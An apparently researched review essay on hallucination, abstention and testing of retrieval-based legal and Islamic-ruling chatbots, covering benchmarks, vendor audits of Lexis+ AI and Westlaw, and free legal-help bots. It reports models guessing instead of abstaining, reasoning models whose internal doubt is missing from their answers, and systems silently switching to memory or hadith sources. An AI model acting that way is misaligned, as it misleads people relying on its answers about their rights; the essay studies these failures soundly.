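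Retrieval does not remove this incentive, as Kalai and colleagues point out, because guessing is still rewarded when the search fails. Their analysis also suggests that a model's memory is a poor substitute for a missing source. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only on that text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A town's rule on deposits or a minor fatwa is probably a similarly rare fact, and a collection is also likely to lack it.

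"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that mainstream benchmarks state in their instructions the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer, as some school examinations have done. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, whose models compete on these benchmarks. Their argument about incentives is convincing, but it rests on a proof about scoring rather than an experiment showing that a model stopped guessing after its developer changed the scoring.

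The rule also requires a good estimate of p, which models do not always have. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

### What models do with incomplete passages

Retrieved passages can make a model less likely to abstain, even when they do not contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply this definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then tested several models on about 1,450 general-knowledge questions, many of which require combining facts from different passages. The table shows how often three models from 2024 abstained.

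| Model | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall is welcome, because many of the passages did contain the answer. Gemini's 100% also probably reflects how it interpreted the prompt, since it must have been able to answer some of the questions. But the models often gave wrong answers when the passages were insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suspect that related text makes a model more confident even when it doesn't contain the answer. The same could happen with a tenant's question, because a search that misses her state's law will still return ten passages about deposits from other places.

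Refusing whenever the passages are insufficient would lose some correct answers, because the models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from training, some from inferences that filled small gaps, and some from correct guesses on yes-or-no questions. With c = 9, that accuracy is probably not good enough for legal or religious advice. For 90% of its answers to be right, a model that answers 62% of the questions correctly would have to answer fewer than 7% incorrectly and abstain from the rest. The correct answers would also lack the source in the collection that the operator promised.

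Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the verdict on the passages with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. A simple statistical model used both to predict errors, and the system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, this increased by 2% to 10% the share of given answers that were correct. Training models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer worked less well, and those models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

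Whether the collection can answer a question depends on how strictly one defines "sufficient". Under a strict definition, a passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. FARSIQA's looser instructions require the model to draw inferences from strong clues, such as a person's nationality from a birthplace, and forbid phrases like "it does not explicitly state". This approach may help with history questions, but it is risky for rulings, because a text that permits selling on credit does not establish that the car buyer's finance plan is permissible.

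*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, using 20 sets of questions with more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some contain a false premise (which the legal benchmarks also test), and others leave out a necessary fact. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The 20 models tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 and early 2025. They abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing information about the patient. The medical questions are closer to what the tenant and the car buyer would ask.

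Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average. That figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the models they were built from, so it may not hold for every reasoning model. The reasoning text often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally detect when a problem has no solution, but their answers do not state this.

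FARSIQA's results fit this pattern. When Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, for every step of the system, its answers scored higher for correctness than with a large ordinary model (4.33 against 4.03 out of 5). But it refused 82% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 94% with the ordinary model. The two models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not be the cause.

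In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, a system prompt that described when not to answer made models abstain more often without causing many needless refusals. The scores are approximate because a small model graded the replies and was right 88% of the time in a manual check.

Newer models have not obviously solved the problem of answering when they should abstain. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 3.66% of questions about Islamic law, slightly more than other models. A low abstention rate is fine for a model that is nearly always right. The three leading models gave wrong answers less than 15% of the time, which still left many wrong answers they could have withheld. These models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

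### Training a model to prefer a refusal

LegalRewardBench, a benchmark by Franzone and colleagues, deliberately leaves the supporting passage out of half of its passage sets. It uses the 100 questions in *Legal RAG Bench* and their supporting passages, with six sets of ten passages for each question. Three sets contain the supporting passage and nine others. The other three exclude the supporting passage and everything else from the same part of the handbook, so that a neighbouring passage cannot give the answer away. The filler passages come from a random draw, a keyword search or a search by meaning.

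Four open models then answered every question from each set, producing 2,400 replies. Another model labelled each reply as an attempt, an abstention or unusable, and graded the attempts for support, correctness and completeness. The researchers compared the replies in pairs. If the supporting passage was missing, an abstention ranked above any attempt, even a correct one. If the passage was present, an attempt ranked above an abstention, so the benchmark also penalises needless refusals. After the researchers dropped ties, 1,220 pairs remained.

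The benchmark tests reward models, which developers use to score replies when training other models. A reward model passes an item if it gives the better reply the higher score, so guessing would pass 50% of items. The table shows how a small model, Ministral-8B, did after training on different sets of pairs.

| Training pairs | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| General | 67.6% |
| Legal | 61.9% |
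| General and legal | 66.0% |
| Legal, with lengths balanced | 81.8% |
| General and legal, with lengths balanced | 84.9% |

The full gain is 25.6 points, but adding legal examples did little until Franzone and colleagues balanced the lengths of the replies. The training method scores a reply by summing the logarithms of its words' probabilities, which are all negative, so longer replies tend to score lower. If each word contributes −0.5, a ten-word refusal scores −5 and a 100-word answer scores −50. A model trained on pairs of unequal length may learn about length instead of evidence. The researchers therefore rewrote refusals and bad answers to resemble good answers in length and structure. The evaluation appears to include rewritten refusals too, so some of the gain may come from recognising their wording. The 25.6 points also cover all the kinds of pair, including those about correctness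 and completeness, so they don't measure abstention alone.

The same model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about US housing law rose 16.2 points, from 54.2% to 70.4%. This would matter to the tenant, but it has little to do with abstaining. Before training, the model answered "yes" almost every time, so it got every "yes" question right but only 0.3% of the "no" questions. Training removed this bias, raising accuracy on "no" questions to 74.2% but lowering it on "yes" questions to 60.7%. Two other models gained less than three points on the same questions.

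A larger limitation is that the study tested only whether the trained models can rank two finished replies, which is easier than writing a good one. It did not test whether they write better answers themselves, or how they would perform in a working service with its own search. No lawyer checked the labels, although labels from three other models led to the same preference for about 92% of the pairs. The gaps are also unusually clear-cut because the whole topic is missing. A real collection often has a passage that almost answers the question, which is a harder test.

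### Abstaining when models disagree

A system can also estimate its chance of being right by checking whether several models agree. Rushdi and colleagues apply this to quotations from the Qur'an and hadith, using data from the IslamicEval competition, in which every system had to give a verdict on every quotation. They combine seven runs, some taken from outputs that others had released and some produced themselves with models from different families. If all seven agree, the system accepts the verdict. If they split five to two, it may abstain, depending on how much disagreement the operator allows.

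The limit on disagreement comes from calibration, a trial on examples with known answers. Suppose that at some limit the system gives verdicts on 100 quotations and gets three wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher, since the system may have been lucky. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the highest true rate u at which three or fewer errors would still happen with a chosen small probability, here 5%:

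P(3 or fewer errors in 100, if the true rate is u) = 0.05

This gives u ≈ 7.6%, so the operator can state with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted verdicts is no more than 7.6%. But trying many limits and keeping the best one makes it more likely that the chosen limit looks good by chance. The researchers correct for this with a union bound, which divides the 5% among all the limits tried. With ten limits, each gets 0.5%, and the same three errors give an upper bound of about 10.5%.

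On the competition's development set, the method beat the best published score once it abstained on 14% of quotations. When it abstained on 44%, 94% of its remaining verdicts were correct. At that rate, it would leave 44 of every 100 quotations undecided and misjudge three or four of the other 56. The statistical guarantee applies only around the 44% level. The comparison with published scores is loose because those scores come from a test set whose answers are not public.

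The guarantee assumes that future quotations resemble the calibration examples. It no longer holds if an operator calibrates on well-known verses and users then ask about obscure hadith, or if the operator replaces one of the models. It also applies to the average, not to each quotation. An average of 94% satisfies the 90% threshold for c = 9, but quotations that barely reached the required agreement may fall below it. Finally, agreement among the models does not prove that a quotation is authentic, because a fabricated saying that is popular online could be in the training data of all seven, and they might all accept it.

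### Falling back on another source

Some operators prefer to give users something even when the collection has no answer. The chatbot described in *Chatbot Hybrid Fatwa MUI Menggunakan Retrieval Augmented Generation dan Large Language Model* uses rulings of the Indonesian Ulema Council, the country's leading body of Muslim scholars, and turns to hadith when no fatwa fits. Firdaus, Safaat and colleagues (2026) built it to do this because the council issues fatwas on particular problems as they arise, so its rulings were never meant to cover all of Islamic law.

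The chatbot first searches the fatwas by meaning. If the best match has a similarity below 0.35, or if a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) classifies it as off-topic, the chatbot runs a keyword search over 12,370 hadith from the collections of Bukhari and Muslim. The comparison system uses the same model and prompt but has only the fatwas.

With the fallback, faithfulness (how closely the answers follow the retrieved texts) rose from 85.37% to 94.39%, while the share of questions left unanswered stayed at 26.83%. These percentages look more precise than they are because they cover only 41 questions. Both systems left 11 unanswered, and the gain in faithfulness is equivalent to fewer than four fully faithful answers. Technical failures eliminated nine other questions. Neither scholars nor users evaluated the answers.

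The fallback was meant to fill gaps but, oddly, did not increase the number of answers. Perhaps the fatwa-only system was already answering the questions in those gaps from fatwas that did not fit, and the hadith gave the new system more suitable text. If so, the fallback improved bad answers without reducing refusals. Firdaus and colleagues suggest adding classical works of fiqh to reduce refusals, but that would help only if the additional answers were right.

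High faithfulness is also a weaker sign of a correct answer after the switch to hadith, because a hadith is evidence for a ruling, not a ruling. The sample questions on the chatbot's start page include how to wash before prayer and what Islamic law says about insurance. Hadith describe the washing directly, so the fallback could answer that question well. But no hadith mentions a modern insurance policy, so a chatbot that missed the fatwa and answered from a hadith about trade would be deriving a ruling itself instead of relying on the scholars' reasoning. It could follow the text faithfully and still reach a ruling that the council rejects.

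FARSIQA has a less visible fallback. If its first step classes an Islamic question as "obvious", the system can skip retrieval and answer from the model's memory, mainly to save money. This appears in both the paper's description of the system and its instructions to the model, which use the length of Ramadan as an example. Even that answer is less obvious than it seems, since the month can have 29 or 30 days. One of the 100 "obvious" test questions the researchers wrote is how many units of prayer a traveller performs. Travellers shorten prayers of four units to two, but the sunset prayer keeps its three, and the schools disagree about whether shortening is obligatory. A short answer from memory could easily omit these details.

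When a question does go through retrieval, FARSIQA discloses more to the user. For each case, the table shows what the answer is based on and what the user is told, according to the two papers.

| Situation | Basis of the answer | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian chatbot: no fatwa fits | Hadith found by keyword | None described |
| FARSIQA: question classed as obvious | The model's memory | None described |
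| FARSIQA: very little evidence | The few relevant passages | Warning that the evidence is incomplete |
| FARSIQA: no relevant evidence | No answer | Statement that it found nothing relevant |

The first two rows are the most worrying, because the authority behind the answer changes and the user may not notice. Someone who opens a chatbot named after the council will assume that its answers come from the council. A knowledgeable reader might notice the change from a cited hadith, but many others would probably take the hadith as a sign of an especially strong ruling. A sentence saying that the council has issued no fatwa on the question, and that the hadith below is not a ruling, would prevent most of this confusion. FARSIQA adds a notice to answers about rulings that it is not a source of fatwas, but users still can't tell from this whether the answer came from the collection.

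Under FARSIQA's instructions, the model is supposed to warn about thin evidence only when it has almost no direct evidence, and not when only minor details are missing. This is a weakness because the model has to decide which details are minor, and it may judge a one-line exception in a legal text to be minor even when it applies to the person asking.

### The cost of refusing

The rule above gives an abstention a value of 0, but a refusal can help or harm the person asking. If abstaining is worth a points, the system should answer when

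p > (c + a) / (1 + c)

A refusal that sends the tenant to a free adviser might have a value of a = 0.5. With c = 9, the threshold then rises from 90% to 95%. If she has nobody else to ask and gives up, a might be −0.5, and the threshold falls to 85%. These changes are small because a mistake does so much harm. When c is only 1, the same two values move the threshold to 75% and 25%. Needless refusals therefore matter most for simple questions where a mistake does little harm, and an operator that applies one strict threshold to every question will turn away many people it could have helped.

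Published figures often omit the share of answerable questions that a system refuses. A system that refused every question would score 100% on FARSIQA's refusal test, so the 97% means little without that share. Calibrated abstention can also withhold correct answers. The majority verdict was presumably right for many of the 44% of quotations that the abstaining system left undecided, and a reader who gets no verdict has to look up the passage.

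When a source settles only part of the question, the system can give a partial answer instead of refusing. It can apply the threshold to each claim, state those that pass and say what is missing. The tenant would learn that her landlord may deduct the cost of damage, and that the collection has nothing on whether a stain counts as damage. She could take that narrower question to an adviser. But the missing information may reverse the answer, so a partial answer is safe only if it explains what is missing as clearly as it states the rule.

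## Tests of commercial legal research tools

Outsiders testing a commercial product can only submit questions and read the replies, whereas researchers who build a benchmark usually know what each system can search and which model writes the answers. LexisNexis also forbids automated access, so testers have to paste in each question by hand. Stanford HAI reports that even Paul Weiss, a large American law firm, spent nearly a year and a half testing one product without arriving at definite measurements, because checking the output took so much work.

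### The claims and the first audit

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both began selling RAG-based assistants in late 2023. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the company avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Neither company published evidence for its claim. LexisNexis also promised only that the linked documents exist, not that they support the answer.

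In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these claims. They examined Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which search cases and statutes, and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's own practice guides. They also put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval. All the answers date from March to May 2024, so the figures are out of date.

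The test used 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice papers, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. The researchers publicly registered the questions after trying only one, so they could not quietly drop those that the products answered well.

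Graders with legal training read every answer. They marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement, and correct if it was accurate and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question. They then checked the citations in the correct answers and marked each answer grounded, misgrounded or, if its key claims had no citation, ungrounded.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as accurate if it was correct and grounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. Another grader relabelled 48 answers without seeing the original labels and agreed with the original label on 41.

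### Rates by product

The table gives the results. The column "hallucinated when complete" leaves out the incomplete answers and divides the hallucinated ones by the rest.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated when complete | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
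| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 words |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 over the whole set of questions, but for Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, much of that advantage came from answering less often. When those two did give a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, while Lexis+ AI's direct answers were clearly more trustworthy.

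With 202 questions, chance alone could move the Lexis rate between about 12% and 22% and the Westlaw rate between about 26% and 40%, so the difference between them is real for this set of questions. Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's longer answers are one reason for it, and a rough calculation shows how much length might explain. If errors were spread evenly through the text and independent of each other, a Lexis answer stretched from 219 to 350 words would contain at least one error with probability

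1 − (1 − 0.21)^(350/219) ≈ 0.31

Length would then account for 10 of the 23 percentage points between 21% and 44%. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably smaller.

The products hallucinated in every category of question, slightly more often when the answer depended on place or date. They were most accurate on questions with false premises. Their scores there were slightly higher because, for these questions only, a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct.

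### What went wrong inside the answers

Because the products list the documents they retrieve, the researchers could compare each faulty answer with its sources and infer what probably caused the fault. A fault can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
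| Source did not apply (wrong place, court or date, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common problem was search. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered an order in a case called *Luther v. Locke*. Its search, which compares texts by meaning, probably matched the order to the question because the plaintiff was named Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times.

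Westlaw more often found useful documents and then misstated their contents. For example, it stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the company that ran the game, which was the defendant.

An error can survive the usual checks, as in one Lexis+ AI answer about drivers who cannot produce identification. According to the answer, police may search places in the vehicle where the driver might have hidden a wallet. The answer described a California case, *Arturo D.*, in which the court had upheld such a search, and cited a later case, *People v. Lopez*, as the source. But *Lopez* had overturned *Arturo D.*, so the answer presented an overturned rule as current law.

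This error can arise because a court that overrules an earlier decision normally describes the old rule first, so the judgment contains a clear passage that matches the question well. If the model receives that passage without the conclusion, or fails to use the conclusion, it will report the old rule. A validity filter like DeepKnown's would not help, because *Lopez* is good law. A lawyer who clicked the link would find a real, valid case on the right subject and would have to read on to discover the mistake.

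A safeguard in Westlaw may have made some errors harder to find. The researchers saw Westlaw state rules from overruled cases without citing any case for them. They suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the text and left out any case that Westlaw's own records flagged as bad law. If so, the claim stayed in the answer without the citation that would have been the reader's best clue that something was wrong.

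### The dispute over the Thomson Reuters products

The first version of the audit, released in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes the criticism of the researchers for comparing LexisNexis's general research tool with a tool that searched how-to guides and checklists. When a law firm's chief knowledge officer asked the Westlaw product the question about Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent, it corrected the false premise that Ask Practical Law AI had accepted.

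Emily Colbert, the Thomson Reuters executive in charge of Practical Law, objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not built for researching cases and statutes. Her team had designed it to decline questions unrelated to its guides. That is a good defence of the 62% of answers that were incomplete, since many were presumably proper abstentions, but a poor one of the 17% that were hallucinated, because the tool should have declined those questions too. Some of the faulty answers also contradicted the guides. When asked about abortion restrictions, the tool gave the overruled "undue burden" test and cited three guides that all discussed the overruling.

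Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw product three times without getting it, and that this illustrated the lack of transparency they were writing about. Colbert wrote that the company provided access when the researchers shared a draft shortly before publication, but Magesh and colleagues wrote that it did so after the release. The researchers then ran the same questions on the product and added the results. The Westlaw product hallucinated about twice as often as either of the other two.

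Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, responded to the audit on Thomson Reuters' blog, saying that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy. The company had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn thought the audit had included kinds of questions that Westlaw's users rarely or never ask. He also pointed out that, on the product's homepage, the company warned lawyers of occasional inaccuracies and told them to do further research.

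Dahn did not give the questions or define accuracy, so nobody outside the company can check the 90%. Even if every incomplete answer in the audit counted as accurate, Westlaw would reach only 67%. If the company's figure and the audit's figure are both right, the company's questions must have been easier or its graders more forgiving of errors and weak citations, and quite possibly both.

Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions do not represent everyday use. They deliberately chose hard questions because those are where lawyers most need research, and because the vendors had claimed to have solved the problem. Only the vendors know what users ask. Testing with hard questions is a fair response to the advertising, but a lawyer cannot learn from the study or the vendors how often Westlaw will mislead her on ordinary work.

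Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "hallucination". Dahn had said in an interview that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and the researchers quoted this against him. In context he was talking about made-up cases and statutes, and most of the Westlaw errors they describe involve real sources. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn proposed replacing "hallucination" with "error", since people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. LexisNexis's chief product officer likewise told LawNext that the researchers had used a wide definition, and that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate.

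### Later evidence on the same vendors

LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the old one. The products have changed repeatedly since, so LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the audit with caution. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on the current versions.

The vendors have also had opportunities to take part in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, which published its first comparison of legal products in February 2025. Thomson Reuters entered its CoCounsel assistant, but that comparison covered tasks such as summarising documents and did not include legal research. LexisNexis withdrew, telling Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the results out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Neither company joined the later Vals test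 of legal research.

Thomson Reuters has instead developed its own benchmark, CoCoBench. A former antitrust partner wrote one of its tasks from a problem he had met in practice (Thomson Reuters, 2026). That should make the task realistic, but the company is testing its own product, as DeepKnown's developers did when they compared theirs with a hosted service.

According to LLRX, a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, in a decision of April 2026. The brief shows that such errors still occur, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often.

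### LawNet AI in Singapore

An operator can also invite a tester in, as the Singapore Academy of Law did with LawNet AI, which answers questions on its research platform, LawNet. Lee (2025), in *AI-powered search engine to help Singapore lawyers with legal research*, reports that the platform has about 10,000 subscribers, more than three-quarters of the country's private lawyers. A fault in LawNet AI could therefore affect most of the profession at once.

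Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* summarises the test of LawNet AI. Resaro, an AI testing company, looked for three kinds of failure. The main one was a wrong, incomplete or unsupported answer, including one that omits an important qualification. The second was leakage of confidential material, in particular the system's hidden instructions. The third was inconsistent answers when a user repeated a question or reworded it without changing its meaning, for instance with typing errors, synonyms, filler words or a different tone.

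Most tests phrase each question in only one way, so it would be useful to test every product in this section with variations of the same question. If a lawyer gets a different answer to "Can the landlord keep the deposit?" when she misspells "deposit", at least one of the two answers is probably wrong, and a tester can discover this without knowing the law.

Resaro's summary contains lessons about testing but no scores, so subscribers can't learn LawNet AI's error rate from it. It refers to a longer case study for the details. One sensible lesson is that ordinary methods for generating test questions fail in law, because newer decisions replace older ones and lawyers can express the same concept in many ways. Another is that a small change in framing can change the correct answer, so a question with too little context has no single correct answer.

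The summary also does not state who paid for the work. Resaro did it within the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) leads with the AI Verify Foundation. Singapore Academy of Law (2025) describes the model behind the product's question-and-answer feature as a joint development with IMDA. Resaro calls its testing independent, and it may well have been rigorous, but IMDA both helped to build the product and led the programme that tested it. Publishing the scores would let outsiders judge the results.

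### The Vals report on legal research

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) does publish scores and, unlike the audit, compares the tools with lawyers answering the same questions. Vals tested three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT, which searched the open web. Six large law firms helped write 200 questions on US law, with reference answers. Another firm supplied lawyers, who had two weeks to answer the questions using any tool except generative AI. Vals collected the products' answers in July 2025.

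At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They scored each answer out of three for accuracy, three for the authority of its sources and two for presentation. Accuracy made up 50% of the final score, authority 40% and presentation 10%.

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the specialised products scored between 78% and 81% on accuracy, compared with 80% for ChatGPT and 71% for the lawyers. The specialised products averaged six points more than ChatGPT for authority, which suggests that a curated legal collection improved their citations, though not the accuracy of their answers.

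The lawyers spent an average of about 23 minutes on each question and wrote short answers. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, they gave the statutory definition and one court ruling, and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions at length and scored 80% to 100%. Vals notes that the lawyers had fewer zero scores than the products, so they were less often completely wrong but more often lost marks for leaving things out. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep researching and apparently no supervising partner to send their work back.

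Lawyers did better than the products when a question required knowledge of trade jargon. One question asked about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised this as a securities question and got full marks. The products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered about real estate.

Vals also reports that the products beat the lawyers on 150 of the 200 questions, by an average of 31 points where they were ahead, and trailed by an average of 9 points where they were behind. These figures do not fit the overall scores. Even if the lawyers were ahead on all 50 remaining questions, the products' average lead would be

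0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points

The reported lead is only 5 to 9 points. Vals may have used the best product on each question for one calculation and the average for another. The overall scores are safer to rely on until Vals explains the difference.

The choice of products is a greater weakness. Vals tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in. A third large provider, vLex, agreed to enter its Vincent AI and then withdrew, telling LawNext that the test did not suit enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer learned that at least one big vendor had taken part and then kept its results private. Lawyers who read the report are therefore unlikely to find the product they use most. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

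Vendors' right to withdraw their products can raise the published average even if every score is accurate. Suppose five products would score 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85, an average of 74. If vendors withdraw the two weakest, the published average is 80. There is no sign of a 2026 edition that might fill the gaps.

### A randomised trial with law students

Lawyers seldom pass on an AI answer unchanged, so it also matters how these tools affect the work of the people using them. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six assignments, such as writing a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. They worked with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources; with o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model without a legal collection; or without AI.

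Each student completed two randomly chosen assignments under each of the three conditions (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025), so differences in ability between students should not distort the result. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools improved quality on four of the six assignments. Productivity rose on five, by 50% to 130% where the gain was statistically significant. In the earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GPT-4 also made students much faster, but it improved their work only slightly and unevenly.

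The 2025 preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but introduced some hallucinations. Students with Vincent AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as students with no AI. The Vincent AI result is the most encouraging for retrieval in any of these tests, though the tool may have made errors that the students caught before handing in their work.

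The trial is also too small to rule out a modest increase in hallucinations. LawNext reports 127 participants, which would mean about 254 pieces of work per condition. If 1% of the work done without AI contained a hallucination, that would be two or three pieces, and even a doubling to five could easily be chance. (*Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from Vincent's current owner, Clio, reports 137 students for the published version.) Two law firms and two law schools funded the research. Neither vendor paid for it, but both gave the students free access.

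Law students, unlike the tenant with the lost deposit, know how to look up a case and have some idea of what a sound argument looks like, so the result is weak evidence of how well she would do with the same tool.

### One answer under different rules

It is tempting to line up these results and conclude that legal AI went from 33% hallucinations in 2024 to 80% accuracy in 2025. The scales are too different for that. Take an answer that reaches the right conclusion, is clearly written and includes the expected case, but also cites one that does not support it. Magesh and colleagues would count the whole answer as hallucinated. Under the Vals rules it could earn full marks for accuracy and presentation and one point out of three for authority:

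50 + (1/3 × 40) + 10 ≈ 73%

That is higher than the lawyers' average. The same answer would meet LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free linked citations if both links led to real cases.

The Vals report gave partial credit for flawed answers, so a tool could score 80% for accuracy with fewer than 80% of its answers free of errors. If 60 answers in 100 got the full three points, 20 got two and 20 got one, the score would be 240 out of 300, or 80%, but 40 of the answers would contain mistakes or significant omissions. In the audit, a bare refusal counted only as incomplete, whereas Vals gave a missing response zero for accuracy, the same score as a wrong answer.

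The 2026 benchmarks of systems with known collections use another standard, counting a claim as supported if a retrieved passage supports it. By this standard, between 8% and 48% of answers contained an unsupported claim. An answer that accurately repeated the old rule from *Lopez* could pass these benchmarks, but it failed the audit because the graders checked whether it stated the law correctly.

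The questions differ just as much. The audit looked for hard cases, while Vals asked law firms for typical ones and told each product which jurisdiction's law to search. Naming the jurisdiction removes one of the main sources of error found in the audit. Neither test let the product ask for a missing fact or used the kind of vague, incomplete account that a tenant would give.

The products change faster than researchers can test them. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Lexis+ AI's answers changed during their study, and their paper appeared in a journal about a year after the tests. Vals took only three months, but some vendors still complained to Artificial Lawyer that such a delay makes scores meaningless. Researchers could solve this by repeating the same questions after each update, as long as vendors had not tuned their products to those questions. To guard against such tuning, Magesh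 and colleagues have kept a random half of their questions private.

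## Records from free legal help chatbots

Operators of public chatbots can see what people ask, while most of the testers so far had to guess. Three free services have records detailed enough to compare: Beagle+ in British Columbia, AVA in the Alaska state courts, and New York City's MyCity chatbot.

### Beagle+ before its launch

People's Law School is a non-profit that teaches the public about British Columbia law. Its chatbot, Beagle+, answers from the school's two websites, and volunteer lawyers check that content for accuracy, according to the school's page on the chatbot. Beagle+ offers information, not advice, and the school instructs the model to tell users when the sites have nothing relevant.

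Before the launch in February 2024, staff tried dozens of versions on 42 questions. The school describes the method in *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025). Staff chose hard questions that real people had asked. The websites had very good answers to eight of them and no answers to 17, so those 17 tested what the chatbot did when its collection had a gap. Five needed up-to-date law, and the other 12 came from recent conversations with an older chatbot.

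Three lawyers graded every answer on two scales, safety and value. An answer was safe if it was legally accurate on points that affect someone's rights or next steps, so a slightly wrong name for an agency did not make it unsafe. Value covered tone, helpfulness and whether the language would help the person act. The table shows four versions of the chatbot that differed only in the model or the wording of the instructions.

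| Version | Safe | Unsafe or very unsafe | Very valuable | Valuable | Not valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, second instructions | 35 | 7 | 1 | 33 | 8 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 1 | 1 | 31 | 10 |
| GPT-4, third instructions | 40 | 2 | 10 | 26 | 6 |
| GPT-4-turbo, third instructions | 41 | 1 | 25 | 14 | 3 |

Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed six of the seven unsafe answers but made the answers no more useful. The third set of instructions told the model to link to its sources and write at a grade 8 reading level, and the number of very valuable answers rose from one to ten. A newer model raised it to 25. Safety hardly changed in those last two steps, so a single quality score would have hidden most of what the lawyers learned.

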